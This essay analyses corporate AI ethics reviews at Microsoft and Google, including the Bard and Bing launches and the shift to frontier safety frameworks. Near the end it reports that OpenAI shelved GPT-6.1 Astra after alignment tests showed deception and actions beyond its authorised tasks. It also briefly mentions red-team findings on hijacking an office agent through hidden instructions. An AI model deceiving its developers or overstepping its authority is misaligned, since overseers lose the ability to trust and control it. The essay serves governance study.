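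An unsigned deal is easier to refuse than a finished product. The sales team loses a prospect, but engineers have not spent a year building the product and the chief executive has not promised it to investors. The deal is also easier to assess, since the reviewers know who the customer is and what it wants. One refusal can still affect many other deals. Google Cloud, for example, responded to a single credit-scoring request by ruling out every similar one.

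Microsoft's retirement of its emotion-recognition features is the strongest example of reviewers' power, because customers were already using them. But the features were part of a service for developers and may have earned little. In no known case did reviewers take a company's main product off the market.

### What the published record leaves out

The companies chose which refusals to describe. Executives told Reuters, Euronews' source, about the IBM case and Google Cloud's credit vote, while Microsoft published its traffic-stop case in training material for other organisations. Anonymous employees are the main source for the overridden cases, which companies have little reason to publicise. Unhappy employees also have little reason to tell reporters about reviews that worked. The reported numbers of refusals and overrides are therefore very weak evidence of which was more common.

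The totals that Microsoft and Google published don't help much either, because they don't include the number of refusals. Microsoft's reviewers could have turned down 1 in 100 of their roughly 1,900 sensitive-use submissions (about 19) or 1 in 10 (about 190), and the published figures would fit either rate.

A count of refusals would miss some of the reviewers' influence. A team may drop a bad idea because it expects the reviewers to refuse it, or change a project enough to get it approved. In Microsoft's traffic-stop case, the customer gave up the idea after hearing the panel's reasons, so a strict count might include it as a withdrawal rather than a refusal. The most informative figures would cover submissions, approvals without changes, approvals with conditions, refusals, withdrawals and reversals by executives.

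Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that company ethics committees could be better than any other solution if they became truly transparent and independent, but that this wasn't realistic.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Reviews usually stopped only small things, and Google's chatbots are the main exception. Google announced its chatbot Meena in 2020 but decided it was too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023.

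Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the engineers who built Google's conversational software, asked the company to give outside researchers access to it, tried to get it into the Google Assistant and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story. As late as November 2022, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani said the company did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". Fortune (2023) notes that this was four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

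For almost three years, Google held back what might have become one of its most important products. It is less clear how much of the delay reviewers caused. Employees told Bloomberg that Google had been cautious partly for ethical reasons, and product staff tended to cite the company's public commitment to ethics when explaining why it was slow, Insurance Journal reports. But executives turned down De Freitas and Shazeer, and they may also have worried about Google's reputation or its search business.

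Companies also lost fairly little by delaying a launch while no rival had a popular chatbot. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on algorithms and discrimination, told Reuters in 2021 that when someone asks a company to give up profits for the sake of society, it answers, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Some of the pressure on other companies to respond came from their ordinary employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that staff at Meta had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster.

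### Google speeds up its reviews

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red". According to press reports of an internal presentation, the company then set up a fast-track review process called the "Green Lane" and pressed the staff who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly. It also planned to let development teams do some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

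A faster review can be just as strict if the company hires more reviewers or spends less time on trivial cases. Letting teams review their own work makes the review less independent. If the company accepts more risk, a product that reviewers would have held in October could pass in January with the same faults.

Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, discussed the new standard with her staff that December. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. Gennai said that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Insurance Journal. Google was discussing this lower threshold at a time when it wanted more products to pass. It is unclear what the percentages measured, so the size of the concession is hard to judge.

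Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also met the executives on the ATRC. Gennai, who attended, described the meeting to her team in a recording that the New York Times reviewed. In her account, Walker told the council that AI was "the company priority", asked for the members' concerns and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

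Walker chaired the council, ran the division that included Gennai's team, and was now passing on the wishes of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A reviewer who objected to the new pace would have had to appeal to the people who had ordered it.

Ethics staff at Google told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Google answered that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Layoffs in January had removed at least three people from its responsible-AI team, including the head of governance and programmes. When the Financial Times reported cuts to such teams in March, a Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate".

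### The change to Bard's risk assessment

Google asked employees to test Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said some of its scuba-diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted a message, seen by nearly 7,000 colleagues, asking the company not to launch Bard.

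Two reviewers on Gennai's team wrote the formal risk evaluation in March. They thought Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai gave the New York Times a different account of her changes. She said that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

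In both accounts, Gennai changed the document, and in her explanation to the New York Times she seems to accept that the recommendation was removed. The accounts disagree about whether she made the risks look smaller or larger. She could have done both, by adding new risks to the list while lowering the severity of those already on it. Settling this would require the two versions of the document, which Google has not published.

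The missing recommendation matters more than the length of the list because, if senior leaders saw only the edited version, they may not have known that the two people who assessed Bard thought it should wait. Had they known, they might still have launched it, as they were entitled to, but they would have knowingly overruled their own reviewers.

Gennai's explanation also fits poorly with Google's rules. The ATRC had decided in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full review, and a normal review could end in non-approval. If reviewers could only list Bard's dangers because Google called it an experiment, then Google met the requirement for a review but removed the reviewers' power to block the launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders hoped the public would forgive the faults of products labeled as experiments.

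The case for a limited release is reasonable and supports the senior leaders' decision, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't have heard the reviewers' advice. A limited release exposes fewer people to a system's faults and can reveal problems that testers miss. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google's reviewers could be much firmer with a research paper than with a launch. In January 2022, according to Communications Today, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper that argued the largest AI models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through his university, the École Polytechnique in France. A year later, two other Google reviewers could not even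 pass on their objection to launching a large model.

### Microsoft and the new Bing

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. On 7 February 2023 the company announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot.

Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some also thought search was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI or its Sensitive Uses panel recommended stopping the Bing chatbot, so this was a weaker form of overruling than Google's treatment of the Bard reviewers. The employees had raised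 general concerns, and Microsoft may have believed it had dealt with them.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the magazine *Technology Record* that testers began probing OpenAI's raw model as soon as it arrived in the summer of 2022. Their findings helped Microsoft plan safeguards for web search and helped OpenAI make the model safer. Microsoft also linked the chatbot to Bing's search results to make it more accurate, and limited the first release.

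That is longer than many earlier products were tested. Still, the chatbot produced disturbing replies soon after its release, especially in long conversations. Critics quoted by GBH (2023) said Microsoft might have caught this with more laboratory testing. Long conversations were a foreseeable use of a chatbot, so the criticism seems fair, though no amount of testing would have found every problem.

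Microsoft's rules may have been weaker in practice than on paper. Five current and former employees told the New York Times that the company did not consistently follow or enforce ORA's guidelines. Three people who worked on the chatbot said that ethics experts on the project could not find out what data OpenAI had used for training. Crampton replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the data. Both accounts could be true if those key people did not include the ethics experts.

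In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of just weeks. He sent the email after Bing's launch, so it can't explain the decision to launch. Crampton said that Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast".

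### The end of the ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the principles from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and say they didn't know how these applied, so the team showed them and wrote rules for subjects that had none.

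In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other groups, leaving about seven people. In a meeting whose audio Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, an executive in charge of AI, said the pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider the decision, and he declined. He also said the team was "evolving" and more of its work would now happen inside the product teams.

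The same month, Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator in a few countries. It used DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions. The ethics and society team had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team proposed two safeguards:

- Block prompts that contained the names of living artists.
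- Create a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither of the safeguards the team had recommended. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo, so it may have chosen other safeguards. The team could only make recommendations, and it had tried to persuade the company by warning of damage to Microsoft's brand.

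The remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team. Montgomery told them in December their work was still vital. After the launch they recorded more concerns, including that users could become too dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a person. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

Microsoft told Platformer that it appreciated the team's "trailblazing work" and had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. A spokesperson told Bove that "hundreds" of employees still did such work. The reply is fair about blocking power, because ORA and the Sensitive Uses panel remained and the closed team had never had the authority to stop a product. But reviewers can act only on problems that somebody notices, and the closed team had been looking for them in the company's most important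 new products.

Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Reviewers sometimes prevailed even when large sums were at stake. Euronews reported that Google Cloud turned down credit scoring, although it expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year. But Google Cloud could hope to enter that market later, while Microsoft was racing its rivals to release a chatbot.

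### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a separate procedure for the most capable models. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the two companies had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that met one of their agreed capability thresholds needed a review, including tests of what it could do, before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

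On paper, this review did well on the first test of blocking power, because the model's abilities triggered it and no employee had to recognise a sensitive use. Unlike most earlier reviews, it also covered flagship products. According to Microsoft, by 2024 its own pre-release review also covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service. But both partners stood to gain from releasing a model quickly, so neither was a disinterested check on the other.

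Press reports say that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its search engine in India before the board had approved it. The rule, as Microsoft described it, seems to require a review before a test on members of the public. Users would meet the same model in a small trial as in a full launch, though a company might argue that the trial is part of development, the way Google treated Bard as an experiment. If the reports are accurate, the board could not itself keep a model offline and relied on product teams to wait for its approval.

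A similar question about OpenAI came up in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The jury saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. According to Futurism, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She was probably referring to the Deployment Safety Board.

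Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made what seems to be the same allegation about the model GPT-4 Turbo. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side was paying. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer isn't evidence that they were.

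Murati's testimony is stronger evidence because she was under oath and describing a conversation she took part in, but it is still one person's account. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he planned to appeal. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati about the review.

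In both the India reports and Murati's account, somebody allegedly tried to bypass the review board. Neither involves an executive overruling reviewers who had refused a model. Reviewers are easier to bypass if they find out about a release from the people who want it. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem. One of them, McCauley, who resigned in November 2023, testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

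## What did frontier safety frameworks take from these reviews, and what did they not?

Microsoft and Google attached their frontier safety frameworks to existing review programmes. Some of the same officials and councils took part, and insiders still decided what to release. The frameworks' central method is to test a model for a few dangerous abilities and add safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold. But that method seems to have come mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and governments. The older reviews continued to cover fairness, human rights and unsuitable customers, while Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance altogether.

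Most of the evidence is the companies' own rules, which show what each company promised but not how often it kept the promise.

### Where the frameworks came from

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first issued in February 2025 and revised a year later, traces its origin to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntarily in May 2024 with the support of governments. The framework doesn't mention Aether, the sensitive-uses panel or any case they decided. Microsoft may have drawn on that experience without saying so, but it had good reason to advertise a long record of AI review.

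Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its research groups, also points to outside sources. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links to texts from the UK government, Anthropic, OpenAI, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the framework follows the "Responsible Capability Scaling" approach that the UK's AI Safety Institute had proposed.

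Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a letter from October 2023, shows more continuity with the earlier reviews. The British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety, had asked the company how it handled seven areas of safety. The company answered the question about capability scaling by describing Google's AI Principles, the team that carried out ethics reviews before launch, and its own review council. It said it was "continually building on this established process" for future models. One idea was to sort models into risk categories before training and let an expert committee relax the safeguards later if the tests supported that.

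Anthropic and OpenAI probably owe much less to the older reviews. Both published their frameworks in 2023, before Google or Microsoft had one. Anthropic, founded in 2021, loosely modelled the levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research group GovAI, counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier AI company to adopt a framework. The influence that Google acknowledges in its footnote therefore came from the two younger companies.

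A history of responsible-AI review was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to write a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including one from xAI, which was founded in 2023 and had no earlier reviews of its own to build on. IBM, which had one of the better-known ethics boards, isn't on the list.

OpenAI's one link to an older company's reviews was the Deployment Safety Board, which it and Microsoft began setting up in 2021. The board may have influenced OpenAI's framework, or the influence may just as easily have run from OpenAI to the board.

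The industry also took a document, the model card, from the older work. Google says that many of the fields Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues proposed for it in 2019 are still common in the industry's cards.

### How Microsoft's framework works

Microsoft screens a model first and examines it closely only if the screening gives it a reason to:

1. **Screening.** Testers measure six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering. They do this at four points between early training and release, and at least every six months after that.
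2. **Closer assessment.** If the model shows frontier abilities, testers look for dangerous ones. They try to bring out everything it can do, for example by giving it extra training, better prompts or software tools.
3. **Rating.** The model gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability.
4. **Safeguards.** If any rating is high or critical, the company adds safeguards and tests again, until every rating is low or medium.
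5. **Decision.** Executives receive the results with a written recommendation and decide whether to release the model.

The table paraphrases the thresholds for two of the abilities. "Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Rating | Help with weapons | Working without supervision | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Nothing beyond public information | Basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person under an hour | Release under the older responsible-AI programme |
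| Medium | Some help for an expert developing a known threat | Software jobs of a few hours, with a person correcting complex errors | Release under the older responsible-AI programme |
| High | Meaningful help for an expert with a new threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Several days' work, or nearly all coding at an expert's level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person with a known one | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost | Further review and safeguards |

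Microsoft's frontier framework adds a check before the older responsible-AI programme. A model that passes this check must still meet the responsible-AI rules. Most of Microsoft's models are well below frontier capability, so they are reviewed only under those rules.

As in the older programme, executives make the final decision under the framework. The recommendation they receive must include arguments that the model's risk is now low or medium, that its added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documents allow a secure release. The executives or their delegates must also judge whether staff honestly tried to find out what the model can do. This is a sensible precaution because testers who don't look hard for a dangerous ability are less likely to find it.

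Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any change to the framework before the company adopts it. Natasha Crampton, who holds that post, came from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), so she is a direct link between the older reviews and the newer rules. The framework doesn't give her a veto over a model, though.

### The Standard absorbs the framework

By 2026 Microsoft had also rewritten the Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, analysing more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The 2022 version was organised around principles and intended uses. The new one separates models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications, and adds the first chapter on how Microsoft uses other companies' AI.

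The Standard sets core requirements for each kind of technology and adds extra ones for particular "scenarios". These scenarios include frontier models, agents (which carry out tasks with some independence), and sensitive interactions, such as long personal conversations with a chatbot. A team that builds a frontier model and follows the Standard should have the same obligations as under the frontier framework. Microsoft still publishes the framework separately, but within the company it is now part of the responsible-AI rules.

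Frontier safety frameworks have also influenced responsible-AI reviews. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities". The triggers for that review concern effects on people, but in this case reviewers were reacting at least partly to what the system could do. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, identified the risk that someone could hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads.

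The product team made Cowork ask before it sent or changed anything, unless the user had already given permission. The team also made it refuse to evaluate individual employees or profile people by protected characteristics. Hijacking an agent is close to the concerns of a frontier framework, but a manager using one to rate staff is a concern for the older kind of review. Microsoft released a preview of Cowork in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

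### Google's councils before and after 2023

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*). Its members included ethicists, engineers, security specialists and machine-learning researchers. They could suggest that colleagues change or slow their work.

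When AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, raised risks outside the committee's expertise, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts, who persuaded it that the system would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts argued for keeping them and showing how uncertain they were. The committee then endorsed the free release of the code and a public database. Outside advice changed the product, but nobody was asking the committee to hold back something the company badly wanted to sell.

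By October 2023, Google DeepMind called its main review body the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council had been meeting for more than five years, so it was probably the earlier body under a new name. If so, its membership had shifted towards management, since the 2023 letter describes it as a rotating group of senior leaders. It drew on a standard written assessment of each risky model's ethics and safety, and recommended whether the work should continue and on what terms. Google also had a company-wide Responsible AI Council of senior executives, which handled novel and high-risk issues much as the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) had.

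Google DeepMind published its first frontier framework in May 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) gave the older council a role. When a model approached a dangerous level of ability, the plan for dealing with it would go for approval to bodies "such as" the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. This is the clearest written case of an earlier review body taking on frontier work.

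By September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0) no longer named the councils and instead required an "appropriate governance function" to approve a release. Version 3.1, in April 2026, kept that phrase. The councils themselves continued, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* and Google's *Progress Report* (2026), on which the table draws.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | Stated role |
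| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, head of responsibility, are co-chairs | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads it | Works on extreme risks from future, much more powerful systems |
| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves model releases |
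| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Gives the board and management recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks |

Google describes only one of the four forums, Launch Review, as approving releases, and has published less about it than about the others. Launch Review is probably the "governance function" in the framework. Applications built on the models go through separate reviews, so Google, like Microsoft, now examines the model and the product at different points.

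### What the older reviews did not have

The biggest change was from reviewing individual uses to reviewing the model itself. Microsoft's panel could approve face recognition inside a prison and refuse it during roadside stops, because it judged each use separately. Judging each use is much harder with a general-purpose model, which thousands of developers may adapt for purposes its maker never hears about. Under a frontier framework, reviewers start with the model's abilities and consider what the worst user could do with them.

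Capability thresholds also gave product teams less say over the targets their systems had to meet. Under the 2022 Standard, the team that wanted to ship a system usually set its own targets. A Microsoft team now can't raise the company-wide limit on help with weapons just because its model is about to exceed it. Applying the thresholds still takes a lot of judgement, because they depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". In 2026 Microsoft added loss of human control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous abilities, but it has set no thresholds for either and says it is still researching how to test for them.

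Google DeepMind's framework has a similar problem. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for risks of significant harm, below the "critical capability levels" for severe harm. For weapons, the two levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and the critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company doesn't explain the difference in practice. The critique still considers the lower tier an improvement, because reviewers have to act earlier.

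#### A duty to pause

In its frontier safety framework, Microsoft makes the unusually direct promise that if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards are adequate. Under its 2022 Standard, discontinuing a system was only one option after a failed test.

Google's wording was always weaker and has since weakened further. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. The corresponding passage in version 3.0 omits this, and version 3.1 states no duty to pause. Google still says that a model which has reached one of its levels can go to outside users only after the governance function accepts the remaining risk. For a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, the function can accept the risk without the usual full assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. The rule doesn't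 commit Google to stop building the model.

#### Stolen models and internal use

Both frameworks cover at length how to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Before 2023, reviewers sometimes decided not to publish a model, as Google's reviewers did with a voice-copying model, but preventing theft was mostly the security department's job.

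Microsoft calls security "the first priority of this framework". For high-risk models, it promises encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated attempts at theft. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Google DeepMind uses a security scale from the research organisation RAND. In version 3.1, it raised its recommendation to "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level may include background checks and teams that watch for threats from employees. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could do all the work of a team of its AI researchers, but says that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

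A model can also be dangerous before any customer uses it, for instance if staff let it automate AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) report in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments for this reason. The company later changed the wording from "large" to "high-risk". Older reviews mostly covered what companies released, although Google once stopped its own testers from generating pictures of people with Imagen.

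### What the law added

Reviewers can now point to some statutes as well as their company's principles. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out what the new state laws demand:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

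Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models.

A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. The state laws probably have a larger effect inside the company, where someone who objects to a launch can now say that it would break a published commitment and that the company might have to explain it to a regulator. But the laws mainly require a company to have and publish a framework, and the company still chooses most of the thresholds. SB 53's full title refers to frontier AI, so its whistleblower rules would probably not protect an employee who reported a biased lending product.

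Under the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft screened models that it expected to be at the frontier, along with any that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Since revising the framework in 2026, it screens every model that the frontier rules in Europe, California or New York cover, so its executives have less freedom to decide that a model falls outside the framework. It also screens models that it has heavily retrained, whether it or another company built them.

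Other commitments became looser. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now promises to do so at least once a year, to match its legal obligations. It had also promised to repeat the closer assessment of a model at least every six months, but now requires this only when the model's risk changes materially. It attributes this revision to emerging industry standards. Microsoft later wrote that the revised framework did not "reflect shifts in operational policy". That may be true of its daily practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the changes to the two schedules.

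### Old cases under the new rules

Microsoft's frontier process would almost certainly not cover one of the best-known earlier cases, the face recognition system that a law enforcement agency wanted for traffic stops, because a program that matches faces has no general reasoning ability to measure. The same goes for another, the credit-scoring system that Google Cloud turned down. Neither system would help anyone build a weapon. The danger in both was that an ordinary customer would use the product as intended and treat some people unfairly.

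Bard is a more surprising example because it was a chatbot built on a large model. Two of Google's reviewers wanted to block it. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google considers a model's severe risks acceptable for release if the model reaches none of the listed levels. None of those levels covers the dangerous scuba-diving advice that employees complained about. The two reviewers therefore couldn't have cited the framework to support their objection, and would have had to rely on Google's other launch reviews, as they did in 2023.

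Microsoft explicitly leaves risks that depend on culture and use to its wider programme. In its framework, the company gives "bias or discrimination" as an example of a risk that may remain after the frontier review, and expects whoever builds the model into a product to do more testing. The wider programme also includes Microsoft's human rights work, such as the assessments it commissioned of its AI in 2018 and of generative AI in 2024.

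Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that the company still has categories for restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses alongside its frontier thresholds. Keeping the two separate is defensible, because experts in biological weapons aren't the best people to judge a mortgage model, and a single process for everything could easily become shallow.

The risk is that companies shift attention and authority to the newer process. A missed weapons threshold can now create a legal problem for the whole company, while an unfair gap in error rates may create one only for the product team. No public count of staff or refusals shows whether this shift has happened, but the number of sensitive-use cases at Microsoft has continued to rise, which is some evidence against it.

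### Google's weapons and surveillance pledges

In its October 2023 letter, Google DeepMind listed the four kinds of AI application that Google had promised in 2018 not to pursue. Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, the same month it published version 2.0 of the frontier framework.

Google now describes its principles as bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Their core is a promise to pursue projects "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The same test qualified the first of the four exclusions in Google's 2018 principles. Google has kept the test but dropped two of the outright exclusions listed with it.

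The frontier framework doesn't replace these reviews. Its misuse rules concern "threat actors" who use a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm, and a government buying AI for its armed forces would not normally count as one. The employees who protested against Project Maven objected to a lawful customer that was open about its purpose, and their objection has no obvious place in a process built around thresholds.

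The change also affects the Responsibility and Safety Council, because it reviews projects against the AI Principles. In 2023, a reviewer who wanted to refuse a surveillance project could point to a written exclusion. That reviewer would now have to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, which colleagues who want the contract can dispute more easily. Google can still refuse such work case by case.

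### Do insiders still decide?

The five tests of blocking power that fit the older reviews can also be applied to the frameworks.

| Test | Microsoft's framework | Google's framework 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is review compulsory? | Yes, for models that the frontier laws cover | Yes, before the first outside release of a new frontier model |
| Does silence mean no? | Yes for models that need the closer assessment, as executives must approve the recommendation | Yes, once a model reaches one of the levels |
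| Who decides? | Executives or their delegates | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule? | Not stated, although the board oversees the programme | Not stated |
| Is the outcome recorded? | Yes, with a public summary | Yes, with a written safety case at the critical levels |

The first two answers are a real improvement, especially at Google, where most product reviews before 2023 were voluntary. As with the Deployment Safety Board, the model triggers the review, so the review doesn't depend on an employee's report. The third and fourth answers have hardly changed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the same complaint about Google, that it doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

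Google also lets its reviewers consider competitors' models. If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This is reasonable as a claim about cause and effect, since a criminal who can already get help elsewhere gains little from one more source. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The procedure now allows reviewers to consider competition, which in early 2023 was an outside pressure on them.

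Outside organizations do more testing than they used to. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general testing, and with eight specialist firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. It has agreements with the US and UK government institutes that test AI. Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 and had several independent companies assess the model.

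Insiders mostly choose when to consult outsiders. At Microsoft, experts independent of the model's developers make that choice. Google says it will involve external parties "as needed", while Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. None of these arrangements gives outsiders the authority to stop a release, so if they find a danger, the company decides whether it is serious enough to do so.

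Microsoft's AI Red Team is close to the separate internal auditors that Raji and colleagues proposed, whose members would also work for the company they check. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look for security flaws and later widened its work, so this part of the frontier process also predates 2023.

One law, in Illinois, will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could at least check whether a company followed its own framework, which outsiders could not do for the reviews of 2016 to 2022.

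### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

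OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, which is good evidence that a developer can now stop a flagship release on safety grounds. Google's reviewers had failed to do this with Bard. OpenAI may have lost little, however, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The case shows very little about what frontier safety frameworks took from the older reviews. OpenAI did not grow out of a company with a sensitive-uses panel or an ethics board for customer deals, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests for deception and disobedience, which reviewers of face recognition and credit scoring had no reason to measure. It is unclear who made the decision and whether an executive could have reversed it. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

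Better evidence that the frameworks drew on the earlier reviews would be a case where people from the older programme at Microsoft or Google held back a flagship model under the new rules. The known examples are approvals. Google, for instance, published a report on why it considered Gemini 3 safe to release. Even a refusal at Google would need careful interpretation, because the company kept its Meena chatbot from the public for almost three years before it had any frontier framework.
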